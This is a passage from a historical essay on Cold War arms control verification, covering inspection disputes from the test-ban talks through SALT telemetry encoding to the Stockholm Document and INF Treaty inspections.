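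Even knowing the exact chance of exposure would not have settled how many inspections were enough. A 14 per cent chance might deter a government that valued the treaty from setting off three small explosions, but a government that expected those explosions to give it a decisive weapon might accept a much greater risk. Eisenhower had wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought that the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with an imperfect one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought that an imperfect treaty would invite cheating, but they also wanted to keep testing American weapons.

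Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay applying arms control history to AI, describes both three and seven visits as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. This is mostly right. Seismology gave no reason to insist on seven when the president would have taken five. But the figure of 20 had come from a calculation, and by 1962 new research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer tremors that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than American experts had feared, which justified asking for fewer visits.

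### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections, they would still have had to agree on what an inspection involved. Khrushchev wanted to limit visits to earthquake zones. Kennedy wanted inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors elsewhere too, and conceded that one might occur beside a sensitive military site. He would accept precautions to prevent inspectors from spying during the journey if they could confirm they had reached the right place and examine it freely.

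The two leaders also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which would have made some visits unnecessary. Khrushchev offered three sites. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the most active earthquake zones, where stations would be most useful for identifying tremors as natural. He asked for several near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of his sites.

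Khrushchev also said repeatedly that inspectors would be spies, and he had some grounds. Soviet police had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given American and British intelligence valuable military secrets, and Eisenhower had spoken in 1959 of the benefit of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave another reason for refusing inspectors, that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The records of the Open Skies talks contain no such admission. Although he was recalling a later negotiation in retirement, his admission makes it more likely that Moscow was also hiding weakness in 1955.

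Kokeyev and Androsov point out that in 1928 the Soviet Union itself proposed on-site inspections of states suspected of breaking a disarmament treaty, while the United States was refusing to let foreigners inspect anything. They write that after the Second World War the West demanded inspection so stubbornly that Soviet distrust hardened into a lasting bias against it.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, the kind of partial ban he had previously rejected. Each side could monitor such tests from outside the other's territory. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately. British and American envoys arrived in Moscow two weeks after Khrushchev's speech and tried again for a complete ban with safeguards against spying. Khrushchev withdrew all his earlier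 concessions on inspection and compared the envoys to a cat promising not to eat the mice or the bacon.

The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It ended their tests in the open air without sending inspectors into any country, and it still allowed underground tests. McNamara had pointed out a year earlier that under such a treaty the United States could keep testing without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union could keep testing too, and underground explosions became routine.

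### How Moscow came to tolerate satellites

By the time the two governments signed the test ban, they were photographing each other from space. In August 1960 an American aircraft caught a film capsule parachuting down from a satellite in the secret Corona programme. The film covered more than 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, a larger area than all previous U-2 flights combined. The satellite had no pilot for the Soviets to capture, and it flew far above their anti-aircraft missiles.

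Moscow objected to satellite observation on legal grounds. *Surveillance from Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Soviet lawyers considered observation from orbit espionage, while the American government compared it to watching a coast from the open sea. In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to ban spacecraft carrying "espionage" equipment, according to a news report from that September, *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*.

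Washington wanted to keep flying reconnaissance satellites without making them a public issue. The *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) advised officials to maintain that space was as free as the high seas and to replace the word "reconnaissance" in public with milder terms such as "observation". American diplomats worded their proposals on space law to avoid restricting the satellites, according to CSIS's *NSC Action 2454* (2019), a reprint of another policy paper from the summer of 1962.

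By then the Soviet Union was launching its own satellites under the name Kosmos, officially for scientific research. Perry's *Recoverable Kosmos Satellites for Military Reconnaissance* describes how observers at Kettering Grammar School in England followed their orbits and radio signals. In 1962, Kosmos 4 returned to Earth after only four days, an early clue that the name covered several kinds of mission.

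In December 1963 Moscow accepted a United Nations declaration on outer space that did not forbid satellite spying. Naval Gazing (2025), a military history blog, says that the Soviets quietly dropped their protests that year because their own first photographs had proved so useful. The timing fits, but a memo from the time by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, suggests that the change was slower. Soviet-bloc delegates apparently still held to their original legal position in later committee meetings. Moscow had less and less reason to want a ban, though. By 1967 it was launching more photographic satellites than the United States, 22 to 19.

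Soviet leaders could keep inspectors out, but American satellites passed overhead whether Moscow approved or not. Soviet protests achieved little, and a successful one would have barred Soviet satellites too. Satellite photographs did help American targeting, as Moscow had feared Open Skies would, but the United States already had them and would still have had them if Moscow had refused to sign a treaty.

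### The promises of 1972

In May 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements that relied on this arrangement. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, limited weapons for shooting down incoming missiles. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both contained the same three undertakings in nearly identical words (text of SALT I, published by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

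Each government would use its own national technical means to check the other's compliance, and neither would interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification.

These promises did not oblige either government to show the other anything or to change how it already built, assembled or overhauled weapons. A shipyard that already assembled submarines under a roof, for example, could continue to do so. If one side suspected a violation, it could complain to a new joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments would discuss ambiguous activities in private.

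The ban on interference restrained the Soviet Union, which was developing a weapon to destroy satellites. Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, counted 16 tests of the weapon in space by May 1978.

### What satellites could count

SALT I and SALT II counted launchers rather than warheads because, as Dewey explains, Moscow refused the on-site inspection needed to check warheads. Submarines and bombers, like silos, were easy to count from above. A missile submarine eventually had to leave its building hall, when a satellite could photograph the hatches over its missile tubes. Bombers were large and stood on open airfields.

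In SALT II, signed in June 1979, the two governments went further and made their weapons easier to tell apart. The treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, and set a lower limit on launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Since satellites could not count warheads, the negotiators counted launchers by type. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted against the lower limit, whatever was inside, including all the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine.

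The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers, but they looked like the bomber version. It agreed to modify them within six months of the treaty taking effect, so that visible differences showed they could not do a bomber's job. The two sides also banned silo shelters that hindered satellite observation, and agreed on a list of how many weapons each had, which they would update at every regular meeting of the commission. By this point Moscow was voluntarily giving Washington some information, but it still would not let anyone in to check it.

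Satellites could not monitor everything. According to NTI's summary of SALT II, neither side could store more missiles at launch sites than it normally needed there. But the treaty did not limit the total number of missiles, and satellites could not see missiles stored in distant warehouses. The negotiators postponed the problem of counting long-range mobile missiles by banning their deployment in a temporary protocol, though the shorter-range SS-20 was already posing the same problem.

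Satellites could also miss a large, fixed object if nobody was looking in the right place. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new radars to warn of missile attack only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country might guide defensive missiles. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 465 miles from the nearest border. According to Dewey, American intelligence had no reason to search there, so it did not detect the radar for around 18 months.

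### The dispute over coded missile tests

Photographs show little about how a missile performs, so each side listened to the other's test flights. During a test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Robinson reported that a Soviet test used about 50 channels. American analysts could use the data on fuel flow, for example, to work out a missile's range, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and associated equipment it could carry). SALT II limited launch weight and throw-weight, so the United States needed these signals to check Soviet compliance.

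The Soviet Union could hide its missile-test data by encrypting it. It had done so under SALT I, and stopped after Washington complained in the Standing Consultative Commission. In tests over the Pacific in July 1978, Soviet engineers used a complex code to hide warhead data, according to TIME's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*. American negotiators proposed a written understanding on which data each side could encode. After Moscow turned this down, CIA director Stansfield Turner pressed for a complete ban on encoding, according to a press report in CIA files.

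Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the matter with Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko that December. Gromyko was ready to ban encryption that impeded verification. But Vance reported in his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko had not yet admitted that withholding telemetry could ever impede it. Without that admission, the ban would have prohibited nothing. The next day Vance told him that the coding used on 29 July would break the rule even in the Soviet wording. Gromyko "did not contradict" him and said he would recommend the revised text to the Soviet leadership, according to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978). Around the time of the meetings, by Robinson's account, the Soviet Union encoded data from another test, this time of its largest missile, the SS-18. In January the Carter administration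 warned Moscow to stop, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979).

The final text of SALT II let each side transmit test data by any method, including in code, but barred it from deliberately withholding data when this impeded verification. A former official who opposed the treaty, interviewed in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called this a "Catch 22". A government that cannot read a coded channel cannot tell whether it needs the data on it for verification. An American official asked Robinson how Washington could be certain that the encoded channels carried nothing relevant. A detailed complaint would also have revealed to Moscow which signals American stations could intercept.

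Moscow could get around the rule without using a code. Robinson's sources said Soviet engineers were developing a system to record the data on board and drop the tapes by parachute, so American listeners would have nothing to intercept. The draft treaty did not specifically forbid this.

American monitoring depended on other countries as well. Early in 1979, after the revolution in Iran, the United States lost listening stations there that had monitored Soviet missile tests around the clock. Officials hoped to fill the gap with U-2s that would fly from Pakistan and stay outside the Soviet border, but the aircraft carried much less sensitive equipment, and Washington was cutting off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and an opponent of the treaty, called the administration's claims about verification a "fraud". He also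 said that the Soviets had not known that the American KH-11 satellite took photographs until they obtained its manual. Knowing what the satellite could do would have helped them decide what to hide from it.

In January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* later accused Moscow of encoding much of its test data and jamming American satellites. The foundation was then campaigning for an American anti-satellite weapon, but its complaint about encoding matched what the Carter administration had said in private and in public.

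## Why did Moscow accept inspectors in 1986 and 1987?

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, no treaty in force gave American inspectors the right to enter a Soviet military site. By September 1986 his government had agreed to let foreign officers inspect its army's manoeuvres at short notice. By December 1987 it had agreed to let Americans inspect its missile bases and keep a permanent post outside one of its missile factories.

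Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that by the time Gorbachev took office, nobody in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, opposed arms talks. The group in Moscow that favoured them took its lead from the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body. The disagreement was over how much foreigners should be allowed to see.

### The offers of early 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that the world get rid of all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the superpowers would halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. He said the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection where necessary.

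Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the 1986 nuclear abolition plan to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, whose team had a draft ready by mid-1985 and waited for a good moment to present it. The drafters thought Washington would almost certainly refuse, which would at least give Moscow a propaganda success. One Soviet general later wrote that if the Americans did accept, Akhromeyev expected to exploit the Soviet advantage in conventional weapons. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously. According to his spokesman, Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev was able to "trap" the generals into supporting deep cuts by adopting a proposal they had written themselves.

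In February General Nikolai Chervov, one of the drafters, told West Berlin television that the Soviet Union would destroy its SS-20s in Europe in front of international inspectors if NATO did the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). This was a limited concession, because inspectors who only watch missiles being destroyed cannot tell whether others remain hidden.

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, a study of Soviet diplomacy in 1986 and 1987, concludes that the Chernobyl accident was not decisive in Moscow's acceptance of inspectors. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, a few months before Moscow accepted them. Moscow made no public announcement for two days, by which time instruments in Sweden had picked up the fallout. The accident showed how badly secrecy could serve the Soviet Union, but the chief of the General Staff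 was still arguing against inspection two months later, which supports Hotta's conclusion.

### The reversal at Stockholm

Moscow first gave way at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states had been discussing confidence-building measures for Europe since January 1984. NATO governments wanted each state to announce its manoeuvres, invite observers, and admit inspectors if another state suspected it of secretly massing troops. The Soviet bloc preferred general promises, such as a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister when the talks opened, called inspection "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence".

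Hotta credits the change to three men: Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet ambassador to the conference. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience when he replaced Gromyko in July 1985. He relied more on his officials' views, which gave negotiators such as Grinevsky more freedom. The KGB and the military opposed them.

On 26 June 1986 Gorbachev invited Grinevsky to a Politburo meeting, which was highly unusual for an ambassador of his rank. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* reports that at the meeting Akhromeyev objected to on-site inspection and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. The dispute continued, and Hotta describes a "quiet war" between the foreign ministry and the General Staff that left Soviet negotiators improvising.

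When Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection, he met a demand that some Western governments were ready to drop. In June British officials had drafted a compromise that softened the demand, and a West German draft replaced it with stronger rights for invited observers. By mid-July all the NATO governments had endorsed a joint package based on these drafts. According to Kosaka, the Soviet Union was not expected to accept on-site inspection under this package, although the Americans still considered it essential.

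On 19 August, Grinevsky announced that Moscow could accept one or two compulsory inspections a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them," he told reporters. But inspectors could check only the kinds of activity that states had to announce, such as manoeuvres and troop transfers, not every movement outside a garrison.

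At the end of the month Akhromeyev came to Stockholm himself to confirm the offer. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. Once he had publicly endorsed inspection, other officers would have found it harder to resist. He added conditions: at most two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, and none over restricted military areas. NATO governments feared that a host could frustrate an inspection by supplying a defective plane, so they suggested using aircraft from neutral countries, according to a September item in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

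The conference agreed on the Stockholm Document later that month. It required 42 days' notice of any land exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Moscow had wanted the troop threshold set at 18,000, and the West had wanted 6,000. States also had to invite observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more.

A state that doubted whether another was following these rules could demand an inspection. The host had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect on the ground, from the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same country. Within those limits, the host could not refuse an inspection or delay it by disputing the reasons for it.

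The host could still hide a good deal. Inspectors could visit only areas where they believed a notifiable exercise was taking place, and the host could bar them from restricted areas, defence installations, ships, aircraft and military vehicles. The two governments had to agree on the aircraft used. An inspector could therefore learn whether a division had assembled in a forest, but not what its bunkers held. The zone ended at the Urals, so most Soviet territory lay outside it.

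The document was a political commitment, not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it, and it took effect on 1 January 1987. That August, American officers made the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, notes that several countries' militaries, not only the Soviet Union's, had strongly resisted on-site inspection.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

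American scientists were working in the region around a Soviet nuclear test site before any military inspector arrived. In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site.

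The first Soviet station began recording in July at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Two more followed. American seismologists worked at these stations, whereas the "black boxes" Khrushchev had offered in 1962 would have been unmanned. Since the Soviet Union was not testing, the stations recorded earthquakes and background noise, from which the seismologists learned how well the local rock carried weak tremors. This was directly relevant to the old question of how small an explosion distant instruments could identify.

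Moscow let a private American group study the ground around its test site, but when Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the group had to switch off its instruments during the explosions.

The two governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. They wanted to settle how to check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which neither had ratified. The Americans favoured burying a cable close to the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the near end, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion is. Soviet experts preferred seismic measurements from farther away, which required less access. The experiment used both methods, and the treaty entered into force in 1990 with new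 inspection rules.

The 1988 experiment came too late to influence Gorbachev's decisions on missiles. But the private agreement of May 1986 came about a month before the Politburo meeting on Stockholm, so Soviet officials were experimenting with foreign access before they accepted it as an obligation.

### From Reykjavik to the American draft

The superpowers were also negotiating over the SS-20 and the missiles that the United States had begun sending to Europe in late 1983 to counter it. These were cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile that could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived and did not return until March 1985.

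At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle that each side would keep 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles worldwide and none in Europe. They also agreed to exchange data, to let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles, and to monitor the missiles that remained, partly through on-site inspection. But Gorbachev would not sign unless Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, and Reagan refused. *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), a history of the talks by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, records that in December Soviet negotiators accepted the principles of verification but were reluctant to discuss details, even of how inspectors would watch missiles being destroyed.

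On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memo in favour of a separate treaty on medium-range missiles. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major new initiative could bring his administration to an agreement before it left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev thought a bold offer would help offset the damage to its image in Europe. By then Soviet scientists had helped convince Gorbachev that Reagan's missile defence was unlikely to work. The Politburo agreed on 26 February, the day of the first new test, and Gorbachev announced the decision two days later.

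American negotiators presented a draft treaty on 4 March. The detailed inspection proposals followed on 12 March, after consultations with the European governments whose territory Soviet inspectors would visit. The United States wanted each side to station about 200 officials permanently at six to 14 sites in the other's territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Inspectors would also be able to go at short notice to any place where they suspected missiles were hidden, and the host could not refuse. An American official conceded that Soviet inspectors could in principle demand to visit CIA headquarters. He said the United States would then ask to see the KGB's, and he expected both sides to show restraint because Moscow had more to lose. Few of his colleagues thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

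Later that month, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Soviet government announced that it would accept inspections "anytime anywhere". On 14 April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, a more thorough inspection system than the Americans were prepared for.

The American record of the negotiating sessions is less flattering to Moscow. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April contained most of the American measures in some form, but left out inspections of suspect sites and of the initial data. It went further than the American proposal in asking for Soviet inspectors to visit private factories and American bases in third countries. Bulganin had complained in 1955 that Open Skies did not cover such bases. By June, according to the history that Staples circulated, the Soviet delegation had offered only a sketchy text on verification and could not explain parts of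 it, while Moscow claimed publicly to want stricter verification than Washington did.

The agency had an interest in crediting the United States, but its account is consistent with the Soviet documents if Gorbachev was making offers faster than his officials could turn them into treaty language. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator on these missiles, told ADST that he noticed the same problem on another issue, when senior Soviet diplomats could not discuss in any detail a proposal their leader had just made in public.

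Gorbachev also made concessions without consulting his generals. In April he and Shevardnadze agreed to include the Oka, a new short-range missile that the military wanted to keep, and invited Akhromeyev to the meeting only after the subject was closed. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to replace Sokolov with a more loyal general.

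### Washington narrows its demands

On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev accepted the destruction of all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, in Asia as well as Europe. A month later the United States presented a smaller inspection plan, which dropped the proposal to station inspectors at missile factories and sharply limited short-notice visits to suspect sites.

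The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Its spokeswoman, Phyllis Oakley, said a complete ban needed fewer inspections because the missile factories and bases would also close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Glitman likewise said in his oral history that a ban, under which any missile is a violation, would be far easier to check than a limit of 100 missiles.

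The wider ban was a good reason to stop counting missiles at the factory, but a weaker reason to give up most searches of suspect sites, because hidden missiles must still be found even under a complete ban. American officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*) that the main reason for the change was opposition from intelligence agencies and European allies, and that the wider ban was secondary. The arms control agency's history supports their account. According to that history, Washington reconsidered after July because inspections would be reciprocal, and weighed their value against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property.

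The CIA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency wanted to bar surprise inspections wherever the Soviets might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, feared that Moscow would use the treaty to "acquire a great deal more of our technology", including technology unrelated to the missiles.

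Inspections could also expose defence contractors' secrets, because private companies made American missiles in plants that often did other secret work. Senator Dale Bumpers argued that Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials doubted it. The Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that one plan under discussion would have sent six teams of 100 inspectors to each country, with access to suspected factories on two hours' notice. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing the intelligence agencies, and that some wanted exemptions.

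For three decades American officials had said that Soviet secrecy was the obstacle to inspection. Once Moscow seemed willing to open its sites, they realized that they wanted to keep many American sites closed. The INF Treaty gave neither side a general right to search. The CIA told senators in its *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* that there was no guarantee against a missile hidden somewhere on Soviet territory.

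Moscow revived one demand that Washington had dropped, for permanent monitoring of missile production. In October Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty would still allow. An inspector could not easily tell them apart, so the Soviet Union could have kept building SS-20s under cover of SS-25 production. Moscow therefore proposed that Americans monitor what left the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled both missiles. In return, Soviet inspectors would monitor a Hercules company factory in Utah.

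Soviet negotiators were less forthcoming about other visits. They resisted short notice, arguing that the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They also assumed at first that inspectors would only count the missiles their hosts showed them. At listed sites, the Americans insisted on looking inside any structure large enough to hide a missile, and the Soviets eventually agreed.

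Moscow was also slow to supply its data, which arrived in four instalments between 26 October and 2 December, less than a week before the signing. In November Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, called the White House to complain that an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was leading the United States to make concessions on verification. The memo recording his call is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*.

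### What Gorbachev hoped to gain

The archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed, so much of the evidence about the military's thinking comes from memoirs and interviews. The political leaders' reasons are better documented.

Gorbachev believed that the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country could not revive until it was free of that burden. Gorbachev therefore wanted agreements, which the Americans would not sign without inspection. But neither of his first two agreements was likely to save much money. The Stockholm Document cut no weapons, and the missile treaty obliged the Soviet Union to scrap expensive new equipment. The large savings would have to come from later cuts in long-range and conventional forces, which Gorbachev hoped these agreements would make possible.

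Fear of the Pershing II gave Gorbachev a more immediate reason to accept the missile treaty. Soviet officials put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO experts calculated 15 to 20. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) attributes the gap to weak Soviet warning systems, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. Either way, Soviet leaders would have had very little time to decide whether an attack was real. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head". In return, he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Pershing II cannot explain the concession at Stockholm, though, because that agreement removed no missiles.

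The wish to win trust fits both decisions better. Yakovlev and Shevardnadze argued for the separate missile treaty partly by pointing to European opinion. In the spring of 1987 Margaret Thatcher told Gorbachev that Soviet forces frightened Europeans who remembered the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and he repeated her point to the Politburo several times. Western governments had demanded inspection for decades and could not easily dismiss this concession as empty talk. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made further agreements possible.

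Gorbachev may also have wanted to expose the West's own reluctance to be inspected. He knew that many in the West thought his proposals were propaganda, and in April 1986 he asked visiting American congressmen why they did not test him by accepting. By 1987 Soviet officials were demanding access to sites that Western governments plainly wanted to keep closed, which embarrassed Washington whether or not Moscow expected to get in. But nobody gives this motive in the National Security Archive's summaries of the Politburo sessions. When Washington scaled back its inspection demands in August, the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed the change, according to Time, which suggests that Moscow was not eager for unlimited searches either.

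Still, Soviet negotiators kept offering more access after they had the treaty they wanted. On 8 December 1987, the day Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, Marshal Akhromeyev discussed the next set of cuts with the American negotiator Paul Nitze. Akhromeyev had opposed inspectors at Stockholm, but he now proposed that they count the bombs on each side's bombers. Nitze refused, saying, "We cannot agree to that."

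## How did inspection under the INF Treaty work, and what did it find?

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered cruise missiles, which fly like small unmanned aircraft, as well as ballistic missiles, and it applied whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Neither side could build or flight-test such missiles again, and the treaty had no end date. Each government had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles, those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres, and three years to destroy the rest, along with their launchers and support equipment. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

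Published counts of the missiles differ, mainly because the two governments declared their holdings twice. The data annex in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* gives figures for 1 November 1987 that add up to 859 American missiles and 1,752 Soviet ones. When the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, the governments revised these totals to 846 and 1,846. Most of the Soviet increase came from 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles, tested but never deployed, which the earlier total had left out. The June figures are better to use because they add up to 2,692, the number of missiles that inspectors later saw destroyed. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists these missiles by type.

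| Country | Missile | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | 718 |
| | SS-20 | 654 |
| | SS-23 | 239 |
| | SS-4 | 149 |
| | SSC-X-4 | 80 |
| | SS-5 | 6 |
| | **Total** | **1,846** |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| | Pershing II | 234 |
| | Pershing IA | 169 |
| | **Total** | **846** |

### Setting up the inspectorates

The United States had no organisation that could carry out several hundred inspections a year. In January 1988 Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create one, the On-Site Inspection Agency, and in February its first 40 or so staff moved into a borrowed office in Washington. Their job was to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. According to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997), many were Russian linguists, former military attachés in Moscow, or officers from the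 missile units that the treaty would abolish.

Harahan, the inspection agency's official historian, explains in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* why the Pentagon was put in charge of inspections. The government's arms control agency had only 188 employees and would have had to borrow most of the people it needed. The heads of the armed services were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases. One of the new inspection agency's three deputy directors came from the FBI and handled counterintelligence. In the spring of 1988 the agency rehearsed inspections at all 31 American sites, with Americans playing the Soviet inspectors and speaking Russian.

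In Moscow, a new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre in the defence ministry handled both the inspections and the messages that the treaty required. A satellite link connected it to its counterpart in the US State Department.

### From the first lists to the empty bases

The two governments began by exchanging lists of the number of missiles, launchers and pieces of support equipment at every site, with map coordinates, site diagrams, photographs, and the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. In June 1988 the United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites, and the Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites. The Soviet Union had more missiles and spread them over many small bases, while the United States kept its missiles at a few large bases in Western Europe.

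The governments updated the lists every six months and reported changes in between. A government had to give 30 days' notice before it started destroying a batch of missiles. If it moved missiles between sites, it had to complete the journey within 25 days and report the route and dates within 48 hours of arrival.

Inspectors then checked the lists in "baseline" inspections between 1 July and 29 August 1988. American teams made 114 visits covering 129 Soviet sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The remaining site was the missile factory at Votkinsk, where the Americans had a permanent post instead. Soviet teams made 31 visits to American sites. By Harahan's figures, the inspectors recorded 7,681 items, 90 fewer than the two governments had declared in June. The Soviet Union began destroying missiles on 22 July, before the inspections had ended, so the difference does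 not show that anything was missing.

A visit followed a fixed timetable. At least 16 hours before its inspectors landed, the inspecting government sent the names of its team of up to ten people, but did not say where they wanted to go. The inspectors flew to an agreed airport, such as one in Moscow or Washington. Between four and 24 hours after they landed, the team leader named the site. The host then had nine hours to get the team there and one hour to stop moving missiles out of the site. The inspectors had 24 hours at the site. The two team leaders could agree to add up to eight more, but in the first three years they never did.

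The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July and asked to see an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia. Its escorts took it there by plane and then bus. The base commander spent about an hour explaining a diagram of the site and its safety hazards, and the team finished its search about eight hours after starting. The American and Soviet team leaders then signed two copies of a report, in English and Russian, on what the team had counted.

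Inspectors could look inside anything big enough to hold the items they were looking for, as Washington had insisted in the talks. They used tape measures, scales, torches, a compass and seals that would show tampering. At the start, one American team and one Soviet team had measured a sample of each type of missile and launcher to give everyone the same standard. If an inspector found something doubtful and the escort could not explain it, the inspector could ask for a photograph. The escort then took two, one for each side, with the inspectors' Polaroid camera. This meant the host controlled what was in the frame.

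Neither government could destroy a missile unless the other's inspectors were there. American technicians bolted the Pershing motors to test stands, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings. They cut up the cruise missiles. The Soviet Union blew up many of its missiles and cut up the vehicles that had launched them. The treaty also let each side dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and the Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s from two bases in Siberia. The last declared shorter-range missile, an SS-23, was destroyed in October 1989. The last Pershing II was destroyed on 6 May 1991 and the last declared SS-20 six days later.

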